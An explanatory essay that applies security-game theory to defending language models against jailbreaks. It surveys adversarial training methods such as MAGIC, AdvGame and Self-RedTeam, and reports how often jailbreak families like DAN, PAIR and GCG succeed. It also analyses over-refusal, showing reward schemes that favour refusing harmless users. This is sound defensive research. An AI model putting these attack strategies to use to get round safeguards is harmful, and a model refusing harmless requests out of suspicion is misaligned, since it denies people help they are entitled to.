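These numbers fit a general result. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that when the payoffs of a two-player game are drawn at random, the leader's best commitment is, with probability one, either a single fixed action or an unstable mixed strategy. A mixed strategy is unstable if the follower has another reply that is just as good for the follower but worse for the leader. In the two-target game, the defender keeps adding coverage until the attacker is about to switch targets. The best plan therefore leaves the attacker indifferent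 between the two, and only by coincidence would the defender lose the same amount either way. In a zero-sum game those losses are always equal, because the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Security games have more regular payoffs than the random ones in the theorem, but the same reasoning applies whenever the two sides value targets differently.

The plan with 70% coverage follows an idea from Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*. They assume that the attacker will accept any option worth nearly as much as the best one, and will take whichever of these hurts the defender most. As the allowance for error grows, the payoff the defender can guarantee falls from the strong Stackelberg value towards the maximin value, but never below it. They also construct a game in which the strong Stackelberg and maximin strategies each fall short of the robust plan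 by at least a quarter of the range of payoffs when the attacker makes small errors.

The maximin strategy keeps its guarantee in every game because, as *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) explains, a player who uses it treats the opponent as a pure adversary, whatever the opponent wants. In the example, using it lowers the defender's payoff by 0.91 against an attacker who behaves as predicted. So "the strongest attacker" can mean the one best at pursuing their own aims or the one who does the developer the most harm, and outside zero-sum games these require different defenses. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a case with three targets that attract the attacker equally. Covering each target a third of the time leaves the attacker worst off, but the plan that guarantees the defender the most covers them about 55%, 27% and 18% of the time.

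### Han and Zhu's conversation game

Han and Zhu's conversation game avoids this problem because it is zero-sum. After a jailbreak, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 1. Every other ending, including a blocked prompt, scores 0 for both.

Han and Zhu define the solution by backward induction, which means working out the last move first. Suppose a suspicious prompt arrives and the attacker has time for one follow-up. If the defender accepts the prompt, it is jailbroken and scores −1. If it rejects the prompt, the conversation ends and it scores 0. If it politely redirects the attacker, it scores −1 if some follow-up would work and 0 if none would. The defender compares these scores and picks the highest. In a longer conversation, it makes the same comparison at every turn, from the last back to the first, assuming that the attacker will send the best available follow-up.

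With these payoffs, it is optimal for the defender to reject every prompt, because rejecting always scores 0 and the defender can never score higher. That includes harmless prompts such as a request for a fun fact, one of Han and Zhu's own examples. Nobody wants this solution, but the payoffs include no penalty for rejecting a harmless prompt.

The full game is also too large to solve, so Han and Zhu look for stability in the neighborhood of the current prompt. Their defense, the Purple Agent, searches for prompts that would get through, remembers them, and blocks new prompts with nearly the same meaning. Let $v(h)$ be 1 if the attacker has succeeded at point $h$ in the conversation and 0 if not, and let $\bar v(h)$ be the average success of prompts sampled nearby. A conversation in which the attacker has not succeeded is in a local ε-equilibrium if

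$$\bar v(h) \;\leq\; v(h) + \varepsilon.$$

The weakness of this test is the average. In an equilibrium the attacker has nothing better to try, which would require a limit on the best nearby prompt $d$:

$$\max_{d}\, v(d) \;\leq\; v(h) + \varepsilon.$$

If one nearby prompt in 100 works, the average success rate is 0.01, so the conversation passes the test with ε = 0.05. But a best-responding attacker succeeds every time, and even one who picks nearby prompts at random has an 87% chance of succeeding within 200 tries. The test fits a far weaker attacker, one who gets a single random try.

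In the experiments, attackers still found many jailbreaks. On DeepSeek-V3, the Purple Agent cut the number of jailbreaks in 200 attempts from 79 to 39 when the attacker used feedback to guide its search, and from 54 to 13 when it did not. On Llama-3.1-70B, with 100 attempts, the guided attacker's total fell only from 34 to 27. These reductions are useful, but an attacker with 39 working prompts is not in equilibrium in any ordinary sense. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that the defense would do little harm to normal use, but they did not count refusals of harmless prompts.

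### MAGIC: training both sides

Wen and colleagues bring the strongest attacker into training by using two separate models, an attacker that rewrites requests and a defender that answers them. Unlike the leader in a security game, this defender moves second because it reads each prompt before replying.

The aim is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best response to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker would never send, and the attacker picks the prompts that work best against that defender. Doing well on average against the current attacker is not enough, because the attacker could switch to a prompt the defender has neglected.

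Nobody can compute this equilibrium for a language model, so Wen and colleagues approximate it by training the two models in turns. They first teach the attacker from examples, because an ordinary model often refuses to write jailbreaks. Then they alternate between training the defender and training the attacker, switching every 15 steps and keeping the other model fixed. The training set has 15,000 harmful requests and 15,000 harmless ones. The attacker rewrites both kinds, making the harmless ones look suspicious. The model being trained makes four attempts at a time, and each update favors the attempts that score above the group's average.

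Another model, Qwen3Guard, judges the replies. The defender gets 1 point for a safe reply and loses 1 for a harmful one. It also gains half a point for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses half a point for answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one.

| Defender's reply | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe answer | 0.5 | 1.5 |
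| Harmful answer | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, plus or minus half a point for following the required format.

On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, this training cut the jailbreak success rate from 36.5% to 2.3% on one standard test, WildGuardTest, and from 70.1% to 19.8% on a harder one, WildJailbreak. Self-RedTeam, an earlier method in which one model plays both attacker and defender, left the rates at 25.5% and 44.2%. Scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed.

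The defended model did less well against attackers it had not trained with. The most effective automated method still succeeded on 55% of requests, down from 75%. In multi-turn conversations, 43% of attempts succeeded, but at least one of ten strategies worked on 85% of the harmful requests, down from 95% before training. The 85% figure is the relevant one when planning for the strongest attacker.

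Wen and colleagues report that the contest gradually settles into an equilibrium. By the end, their trained attacker succeeds against the trained defender on 9% of requests, slightly less often than an untrained attacker (10.5%). But the automated method that succeeded on 55% of requests, though from a different test set, suggests that the attacker model missed better responses. An equilibrium between two trained models rules out only the attacks that the attacker model could learn to write.

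### What a safe refusal costs

Wen and colleagues also prove a safety theorem. Let $r(a,y)$ be the defender's reward for giving reply $y$ to prompt $a$, and call a reply safe if its reward is at least zero. Assume that every prompt has at least one safe reply, such as a refusal. Then in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender never gives an unsafe reply to any prompt.

The proof uses the fact that the defender can always refuse, so its best response to any prompt earns at least zero on average. The defender can also earn the highest reward available for that prompt by always giving the reply that earns it. If it sometimes gave a reply with a lower reward, its average would fall below that maximum, and it would not be best-responding. So every reply it gives earns the maximum, which is at least zero. This result is stronger than the corresponding one for Self-RedTeam, which guarantees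 safety only on average over the replies a model might give.

The assumption is easy to satisfy because a refusal always scores at least 0.5 under MAGIC's rewards, even when the request is harmless. A model that refuses every request is therefore perfectly safe by the theorem's definition. Such a model would not be in equilibrium, because a safe answer to a harmless request scores 1.5. A defender that could always tell harmful requests from harmless ones would never refuse a harmless one.

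Real models often can't tell. Suppose a prompt has a probability $q$ of being harmful, and the model must either refuse or answer in full. Refusing scores $1.5q + 0.5(1-q)$ on average, and answering scores $-1.5q + 1.5(1-q)$. Refusing is better when

$$0.5 + q \;>\; 1.5 - 3q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > 0.25.$$

The reward therefore favors refusing a prompt even when nearly three quarters of the people who send it mean no harm. If $q$ is 10%, the model should answer, and one answer in ten will be harmful, so the theorem's guarantee does not extend to a defender that has to guess. If the model can find a partial answer that is safe either way, that answer would earn a higher reward than refusing whenever $q$ is below one half.

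The measured effect on harmless users depends on the model. Wen and colleagues tested models on 250 harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. After training, the number left unanswered rose from 2 to 8 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0 to 14 for Qwen2.5-14B. On plainly worded harmless prompts, the larger model left 11% unanswered, up from 6%, while the smaller model's rate barely changed.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how many suspicious-looking prompts are really harmful and how serious the harm is. On WildJailbreak, training cut the attack success rate against the larger model from 58.3% to 7.6%. If one suspicious-looking prompt in 100 is harmful, then among 10,000 of them the training prevents about 51 harmful answers and turns away about 554 harmless users, or about 11 users per harmful answer. Most people would accept that ratio to prevent answers about nerve agents, but not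 to prevent answers that are merely rude.

Training against a strong attacker seems to have helped harmless users more than it reduced jailbreaks. When Wen and colleagues trained the smaller model on plain harmful requests with no attacker, 12.7% of jailbreaks on WildJailbreak succeeded, compared with 19.8% for the full method. But that model answered half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, while the full method answered 97%. With an attacker that never learned, 12.7% of jailbreaks again succeeded, and the model answered 92% of those harmless prompts. This is likely because the attacker disguises harmless requests too, so the defender has to identify the request behind a strange prompt and cannot score well by refusing them all.

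## The case for modeling how attackers choose

The maximin plan for the two-target game, 80% coverage of the first target, loses 0.8 on average against careless and skilled attackers alike, so the defender never benefits from an attacker's mistakes. Researchers who model attackers' behavior consider this wasteful. They argue that people's errors are regular enough to predict, and that a defender who predicts them can use scarce protection better.

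Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, add that a plan built for a perfectly rational attacker may fail against one who decides differently. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, give an example in which the loss is large. The follower has two options, worth 0.9 and 1 whatever the leader does. If the follower takes the better option, the leader earns 0.9 from the first of two actions and 1.1 from the second, so a leader who expects a perfect follower picks the second. But if the follower takes the worse option, the leader loses 99 with the second action and would have earned 100 with the first. The follower gives up only 0.1 by making this mistake, but if it happens 31% of the time, the leader who picked the second action loses about 30 on average instead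 of gaining 1.1.

The maximin strategy avoids this problem because the first action never earns less than 0.9. A behavioral defense therefore has to beat both the maximin strategy and the best-response plan to justify the extra work of modeling attackers.

### The quantal response rule

Let $U_i$ be the attacker's expected payoff from option $i$. Under quantal response, the attacker chooses that option with probability

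$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}}.$$

The two extremes of λ follow from the formula because every term equals 1 when λ is zero, and the term for the best option becomes far larger than the others as λ approaches infinity. In between, option $i$ is $e^{\lambda(U_i-U_j)}$ times as likely as option $j$, so attackers make large mistakes less often than small ones. The same probabilities arise if attackers always pick what looks best to them but misjudge each payoff by a random amount, provided the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve. That may be a fair description of a jailbreaker guessing which trick will work.

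In the two-target game, where the two attacks are worth $4(1-c)$ and $c$, an attacker with λ = 1 chooses the first target with probability

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{4(1-c)}}{e^{4(1-c)} + e^{c}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{5c-4}},$$

and the defender's expected loss is

$$L(c) = 4(1-c)\,q_1 + c\,(1-q_1).$$

| Coverage of the first target | Share of attacks on the first target | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 0.80 |
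| 90% | 38% | 0.711 |
| 93% | 34% | 0.707 |
| 100% | 27% | 0.73 |

At 80% coverage of the first target, attacks split evenly between the two. Moving the guard towards the first target then reduces the loss there by four times as much as it adds at the second, so the average loss falls. As coverage of the first target rises, more attackers choose the second, and at about 93% this offsets the benefit of moving the guard any further. The expected loss is then 0.71, compared with 0.80 at 80% coverage. Against a best-responding attacker, the expected loss at 93% coverage would be 0.93.

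The saving shrinks as attackers improve. With λ = 4, the best coverage is 83% and the loss is 0.78. If λ is below about 0.64, the guard should never leave the first target.

In this game, a more careful attacker is always worse for the defender, but this is not necessarily true when the two sides value targets differently. Rahman and colleagues simulated attacks on computer networks and found that the defender's best achievable result was lowest at a λ of about 0.5, which describes a moderately confused attacker.

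### Prospect theory and anchoring

Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, models errors as biased in known directions, whereas quantal response models them as random. Under prospect theory, people overestimate small probabilities, underestimate large ones, and weigh a loss a little more than twice as heavily as an equal gain. An attacker who fits the theory values each target with these biases and picks the one with the highest value.

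Anchoring is a bias towards seeing probabilities as more even than they are. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) models the perceived value of a true probability $p$ among $n$ possibilities as $(1-\delta)p + \delta/n$, where $\delta$ is the strength of the bias. Żychowski and Mańdziuk note that researchers have no consensus on which model fits people best.

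A defender who relies on a single predicted choice can become overconfident. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.5 in the two-target game. Even a guard who never leaves the first target then seems to the attacker to be there only 75% of the time. Attacking the first target looks worth 1 and attacking the second looks worth 0.75, so the attacker chooses the first and runs into the guard every time. A defender who trusted this model would expect to lose nothing, but would lose 1 to an attacker who correctly perceived where the guard was.

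### What people did in the laboratory

Yang and colleagues tested these models on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They used the game with eight gates and three guards that had helped persuade PROTECT's designers to adopt quantal response. First, 80 people played 35 games each, and the researchers fitted λ by maximum likelihood, which finds the value that makes the observed choices most probable. They got 0.55, compared with 0.76 using data from an earlier experiment.

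New participants then faced ten defenses on each of seven sets of payoffs, with at least 80 people attacking each combination. Each person played 40 games and received 50 cents plus a cent for every point won, for an average bonus of $1.45. Participants learned which attacks had succeeded only at the end.

With either value of λ, the quantal response defense did significantly better than the maximin strategy on all seven sets of payoffs, and significantly better than the best-response plan on six. It also beat a defense based on prospect theory with standard parameters on all seven. But the defender's results varied least from one participant to the next under the maximin strategy, and its worst result was usually better than the worst result of any other defense.

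One game shows why the best-response plan did poorly. The plan left two gates unguarded because attacking either one earned a guaranteed 1 point, no more than the other gates were worth on average. About a third of participants took the guaranteed point, and the defender lost 6 points when one of these gates was attacked.

Quantal response predicted individuals' choices no better than best response did. The most likely target was the same gate under both models, and 67% of choices were for other gates. But quantal response better predicted how those other choices were spread. By one measure, the distance between predicted and actual shares was about 0.22 for quantal response, compared with 0.76 for best response and 0.81 for prospect theory. This is useful to a developer who faces thousands of jailbreakers, but much less so against a single determined one.

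Quantal response treats errors as random, so it also did not account for people's tendency to attack the least protected gate even when it offered a poor reward. Yang and colleagues revised the model to give that gate extra weight and tested it on four new sets of payoffs. In two of them, an attack on that gate would cause the defender a large loss, and more than 10% of participants attacked it under the ordinary quantal response plans. The revised plan gave it more coverage, nobody attacked it, and the defender did significantly better. In the other two, little was at stake at that gate, and the plans performed about equally well.

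### SUQR: weighing what the attacker can see

Subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR, takes this idea further. It keeps the quantal choice rule but drops the assumption that attackers multiply payoffs by probabilities. Instead, they add up visible features, each with its own weight. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, use

$$\hat U_t = w_1 c_t + w_2 R_t + w_3 P_t,$$

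where $c_t$ is the coverage of target $t$, $R_t$ is the attacker's reward for success and $P_t$ is the penalty for getting caught, a negative number. They put $\hat U_t$ in place of $U_t$ in the quantal response rule and set λ to 1, because the weights already determine how consistently the attacker chooses.

They fitted the weights by maximum likelihood to the choices of 33 people in ten games and got −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for the penalty. Raising a gate's coverage by ten percentage points therefore cut the odds of an attack on it, relative to any other gate, by about 63%. The gate's reward would have to rise by about 2.7 points to offset this.

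Under ordinary quantal response, the effect of extra coverage depends on the stakes. Ten more percentage points of coverage lower the expected payoff by 2 at a gate where the attacker can win or lose 10, but by only 0.2 at a gate where the stakes are 1. Under SUQR, the effect is the same at both gates. Someone maximizing expected payoff would be wrong to ignore the stakes this way, but SUQR describes people better. Nguyen and colleagues tested statistically whether the predicted shares matched the actual ones on 100 other sets of payoffs. SUQR passed on 51% of them and quantal response on 8%. Adding the defender's payoffs as two more features lowered SUQR's score to 44%.

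SUQR still failed on about half of the games, and its weights changed with the setting. When Nguyen and colleagues expanded the game to 24 gates and nine guards, the weight on coverage went from −9.85 to −15.29, though the features' order of importance stayed the same. A developer could probably use the same form of model for jailbreaking, but would need new features and weights. Jailbreakers aren't shown a percentage for each prompt, and may instead go by how many people say it works or how little effort it takes to copy.

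### How much data the models need

*Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015) gives the number of observed attacks a defender needs to fit SUQR and two more flexible models. Let $T$ be the number of targets, let $\alpha$ be the most by which the fitted model's prediction error may exceed the lowest error possible for a model of that kind, and let $\delta$ now be the chance of exceeding that limit.

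| Model | Assumption | Attacks needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SUQR | The same weights apply to every target | $\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + \log\frac{T}{\alpha}\right)$ |
| Generalized SUQR | Each target also has its own fixed appeal | $\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + T\log\frac{T}{\alpha}\right)$ |
| Flexible model | Attackers respond smoothly to coverage | $\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{T^{T+1}}{\alpha^T}\right)$ |

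Halving $\alpha$ takes at least four times as much data for every model. The amount of data needed hardly depends on the number of targets for standard SUQR, and grows slightly faster than the number of targets for the generalized form. For the flexible model it soon becomes impractical, since $T^{T+1}$ is 100 billion with ten targets. The constant factors are large, so the formulas are better for comparing models than for estimating how much data to collect. On data from paid players, with about 40 attacks against each of 16 defenses, SUQR predicted better than the flexible model.

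A model can predict well and still lead to a poor defense, because the defender will use it to choose a new strategy, and attackers may respond to that strategy in ways that don't appear in the data. As an extreme example, attacks in the two-target game split evenly at 80% coverage for every value of λ, so the defender couldn't estimate λ even from a million attacks. At 90% coverage, an attacker with λ = 1 chooses the first target 38% of the time and one with λ = 4 only 12% of the time, so 100 attacks would be enough to distinguish them.

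Sinha, Kar and Tambe therefore recommend observing attacks against many strategies, even if that means fewer attacks against each. A developer with a year of logs from one unchanged model has many attacks against a single strategy. A few strategies may be enough when the attacker's utility is a linear function of coverage. De Nittis and Trovò describe a method that learns such an attacker's preferences from the responses to only three defender strategies.

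Mistakes can also make attackers easier to learn about. A perfect attacker reveals which option is best, but not by how much. Under quantal response, the frequencies of two choices reveal the difference between their payoffs:

$$U_i - U_j = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{q_i}{q_j}.$$

If λ is 1 and twice as many attackers choose one target as another, the first is worth about 0.69 more to them. Wu, Fang and colleagues use this relationship to recover payoffs in general Stackelberg games. Suppose that the leader has $m$ actions and the follower has $n$. If the leader could see the follower's exact probabilities, responses to $m$ different strategies would be enough, however large $n$ is. A leader who sees one choice at a time needs on the order of

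$$\frac{m\,\log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\varepsilon^2}$$

observations, where $\varepsilon$ sets the precision, $\delta$ is again the chance of failure and $\rho$ is the smallest probability with which the follower picks any option. With a perfectly rational follower, the number can grow exponentially with the size of the game in the worst case.

This method needs a value for λ from another source, because λ depends on the units of the payoffs, as it did for PROTECT. Wu, Fang and colleagues take λ from earlier experiments, where estimates ranged from 4 to 16 for payoffs between 0 and 1. They tested the method only on simulated players. The $\rho$ in the formula is a bigger problem for a developer. If one jailbreaker in 10,000 tries a kind of attack, learning its appeal takes about 1,000 times as many observations as for an attack that one in ten tries, and the rare attack may well be the most harmful.

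### Are paid players a guide to attackers?

Participants in Yang and colleagues' main experiment played for cents and spent an average of 42 seconds on each game. The researchers concede that neither the conditions nor the players match real security, but argue that their models rest on features of human choice that many other studies support. They also suggest that a cautious defender could start with a λ that assumes a nearly perfectly rational attacker and adjust it as evidence arrives.

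Nguyen and colleagues recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit. These experts chose only slightly better than online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. At those values, an expert was about 2.5 times as likely to choose an option as one worth a point less, and a worker was about 2.2 times as likely. Against the experts, a SUQR defense with weights fitted to online players beat the best-response plan on all 22 sets of payoffs, significantly so on 19. It also won more often than it lost against MATCH, a rival method that limits losses without predicting choices.

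People with a background in security evidently make these errors too, although the doubt about attackers who plan for months remains. The data may also leave out the most careless attackers, since Nguyen and colleagues discarded online players who failed either of two trivially easy games.

Jailbreaking probably differs most from Yang and colleagues' experiments in allowing repeated attempts. Their participants made one choice per game and got no feedback until the end, but a jailbreaker sees the model's answer at once and can try again. Someone who picks the most effective prompt only 34% of the time has a better than 98% chance of picking it at least once in ten independent attempts. A defense that relies on attackers choosing badly would soon stop working against such a person, unless the developer limits the number of attempts.

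Feedback also changes what people choose. De Nittis and Trovò describe repeated games in which players tended to return to targets similar to those they had attacked successfully and to avoid targets similar to those where they had failed. SUQR did badly on these data. Its fitted weight on coverage was positive, which implies that players preferred more heavily guarded targets, although they actually attacked targets with moderate to low coverage. A later model, SHARP, accounts for players learning from past results and misjudging probabilities. In its fitted curve, players gave too little weight to low and medium probabilities and too much to high ones, the reverse of what prospect theory predicts.

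### When many options are variants of one idea

In quantal response, the relative odds of two options never depend on what else is available. This distorts predictions when some options are nearly the same. Suppose jailbreakers are evenly divided between role-play and translation. If an analyst replaces the single role-play entry with nine variants that work equally well, the rule predicts that 90% of attackers will use role-play, though nothing about the attackers has changed. SUQR has the same flaw because it uses the same choice rule.

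This error can outweigh the benefit of using the model. In the two-target game with λ = 1, suppose that the defender lists the second target five times, once for each variant of an attack that the same guard would stop. The model then overestimates the threat to that target, and the resulting strategy gives the first target only 78% coverage. Against the real attackers, who still see two targets, the defender loses 0.84 on average, compared with 0.80 under the maximin strategy.

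*Choices are not independent* (Mai and Sinha, 2022) addresses this with nested quantal response, which groups similar options into families. We can think of the attacker as choosing a family and then a member of it. If a family has $n$ equally good members, it has $n^{\mu}$ times the weight of a single such option in the first choice, where $\mu$ is close to 0 if the members are nearly identical and 1 if they are unrelated. With $\mu = 0.5$, the nine role-play variants together attract 75% of attackers instead of 90%.

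The right value of $\mu$ for jailbreaks has to be estimated from data. Nine variants on a forum may attract more people than one variant would because more people come across them. Nested models also take more computation, and Rahman and colleagues kept the ordinary rule even though their network included three interchangeable machines with the same flaw. Data may be less of an obstacle. Ling and Oh's *Learning Attacker Utilities in Nested-Logit Security Games* shows that a defender can learn attackers' payoffs about as quickly under a nested model as under the simpler one, once someone has decided which options belong together.

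## Building a limited attacker into safety training

Nobody seems to have fitted quantal response or SUQR to the choices of human jailbreakers. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a user study, scored participants by the most detailed answer they obtained, which measures their skill rather than how they choose. Zhu (2025), in *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, proposes a theory in which prompts give a language model human-like biases, but does not estimate those biases from people. So a developer has no measured λ to start from. Some safety training already uses an attacker with the same mathematical form, though its designers chose it for other reasons.

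### The attacker in AdvGame

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvGame, which trains two separate language models against each other. The attacker receives a plainly worded request, either harmful or harmless, and rewrites it. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and replies. If the request was harmful, the attacker scores when the defender complies, and the defender scores by deflecting, which means talking safely about something related. If the request was harmless, the attacker scores when the defender deflects, and the defender scores by helping.

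The attacker could cheat by changing the prompt's subject, so a judge model checks that each rewritten prompt keeps the original meaning. A prompt that fails this check never ranks above one that passes.

The game is not zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues argue that an attacker who gained whatever the defender lost could win too easily by making the defender write gibberish, which no jailbreaker wants. Half of the attacker's job is to make the defender refuse harmless requests. Few people try to do this, so that half represents ordinary users whose innocent questions sound suspicious.

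For each request, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender writes two replies to each. The judge picks the better reply to each prompt, then compares the two winning replies to decide which prompt was the better attack. Training then shifts the attacker towards the better prompt and the defender towards the better replies. The prompts and replies come from moving averages of the two models' recent versions, which makes training more stable.

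### The penalty as quantal response

AdvGame's attacker maximizes its reward minus a penalty for writing differently from a reference model, which is the model it started as. For a given request, let $\rho(x)$ be the probability that the attacker writes prompt $x$, $\rho_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the probability that the reference model writes it, and $R(x)$ the attacker's average reward from it. The attacker maximizes

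$$\sum_x \rho(x)\left[R(x) - \beta \log\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right],$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A small increase in $\rho(x)$ changes this sum at the rate

$$R(x) - \beta\log\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x)} - \beta.$$

At the optimum the rate is the same for every prompt, because otherwise the attacker could gain by moving probability from one prompt to another. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for $\rho(x)$ gives

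$$\rho^*(x) = \frac{\rho_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}}{\sum_{x'}\rho_{\text{ref}}(x')\,e^{R(x')/\beta}}.$$

This is the quantal response rule with λ = 1/β, except that each prompt is also weighted by its probability under the reference model. Paulus and colleagues give the formula but do not connect it to bounded rationality. They justify the penalty by saying that it keeps prompts readable and makes the optimization easier.

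When β is very large, λ is close to 0 and the attacker writes whatever the reference model would write. The attacker is then an untrained model attempting a jailbreak, which is a more realistic beginner than someone choosing at random from all possible prompts.

The starting weights also handle near-identical options. If the reference model uses role-play half the time and every prompt works equally well, role-play accounts for half the attacks whether an analyst lists one variant or nine.

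AdvGame uses β = 0.1, so λ is 10. A one-point gap in reward means the judge prefers the better prompt's result 73% of the time. If the judge prefers one prompt's result to another's 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the penalty allows the attacker to multiply the reference model's odds of writing the better prompt by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Among prompts that the reference model might plausibly write, this attacker is close to a best responder.

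The attacker is limited mainly in which prompts it considers. Suppose the reference model is $10^{80}$ times less likely to write a certain string of random symbols than a plain sentence. The attacker would use the two equally often only if the judge's odds favored the string's result by 100 million to one.

These figures describe the best the attacker could do under its objective. Actual training stops after 1,000 steps or 48 hours, so the trained attacker may be some way from λ = 10.

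### What AdvGame achieved

Paulus and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The first five rows show the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last row shows the percentage of harmless prompts the model answered.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (prewritten attacks) | 31.6 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 6.4 |
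| DAN ("Do Anything Now" prompts) | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 42.0 |
| PAIR (a model that keeps revising its prompt) | 45.0 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 9.1 |
| GCG (a search for strings of symbols) | 61.6 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 24.4 |
| Harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks | 100.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 69.9 |

AdvGame's attacker almost never writes text like GCG's strings, which still work about a quarter of the time. Paulus and colleagues leave such attacks to separate filters that detect unnatural text, which is reasonable as long as the developer runs those filters.

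The attacker's skill mattered less than how replies were scored and whether training used moving averages. When Paulus and colleagues taught the attacker only the required output format and not how to jailbreak, 16.6% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the resulting Qwen defender, compared with 8.5% for the full method. Training against this unskilled attacker still gave about 87% of the full method's improvement on that test. Scoring replies one at a time instead of in pairs raised the attack success rate to 30.8%, and dropping the moving averages raised it to 49.5%.

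### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, the single-model method that Wen and colleagues compared with MAGIC. Its main rewards are zero-sum and have the same form as MAGIC's. In each role, the model reasons privately before it writes, and the other role sees only what it writes.

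Self-RedTeam also penalizes divergence from a reference model, but it applies the same penalty to both roles. In quantal response terms, the designers cannot make the attacker more error-prone without also constraining the defender. AdvGame's two models could have different penalties, although Paulus and colleagues use the same one for both.

Paulus and colleagues also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender, because the right prompt would bring out that ability. Self-RedTeam's results suggest that using one model for both roles is less damaging than this implies. On Qwen2.5-14B, Self-RedTeam cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak and from 21.8% to 10.8% for PAIR. Training the model only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks, left the WildJailbreak rate at 50.5%. Self-RedTeam helped less against X-Teaming, which plans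 attacks over several turns, lowering its success rate only from 76% to 66%.

When Paulus and colleagues tested both systems on Qwen2.5-7B, 41.1% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against Self-RedTeam and 8.5% against AdvGame. But Self-RedTeam answered more of the harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks (98.4% compared with 94.4%). The systems also differ in their rewards, judges and training methods, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from sharing a model.

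### Attackers that repeat themselves

A quantal attacker spreads its attempts over many options, but models trained to attack often use only a few. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks. When the defender learned too, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

Training both sides does not always prevent this. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks became less varied when both models were trained with GRPO, a common method that reinforces the better attempts in each group a model generates. Two recent techniques for preserving variety did not help. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the effect in three runs with different models. The attackers kept 61% to 63% of their original variety, measured by how much their prompts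 for the same request differed, while their success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

Tava's attackers earned one point for a success and had a β of 0.005, which nominally makes λ 200. This value is only a rough guide because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Since Tava did not vary β, we can't tell from its runs whether a larger penalty would have kept the attacks more varied.

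A repetitive attacker leaves gaps in the defender's training. *DACE* (2026) describes how the attacker settles on a few rewarding strategies while the defender forgets how to handle earlier ones. To fix this, it rewards the attacker for using varied strategies and keeps showing the defender old attacks. In effect, the designers stop relying on the attacker's choices to decide which attacks the defender practices against.

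OpenAI kept attacks varied in another way, by training its attacker model, GPT-Red, against many defenders with different weaknesses. GPT-Red was trained mainly in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that early versions of the model often fell back on a narrow class of attacks when they faced a single defender. With many defenders, the attacker learned to probe each one, and attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

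### Starting with a random adversary

Training against a limited attacker can also prepare a defender that will eventually face a perfect one. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, trained simulated robots to balance, walk and swim while an adversary applied forces to disrupt them. If the adversary is too good at the start, it can prevent a robot from ever succeeding, which leaves the robot little to learn from.

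They therefore gave the adversary a bonus for acting randomly. If $J(a)$ is the robot's expected score when the adversary applies force $a$, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the bonus, the adversary's best strategy is to choose $a$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{-J(a)/\alpha}.$$

This is quantal response with λ = 1/α. Training starts with a large α, so the adversary acts almost at random, and then gradually reduces α towards zero. Each reduction must keep the robot's expected average score above a set threshold. By the end, the adversary is close to a best responder.

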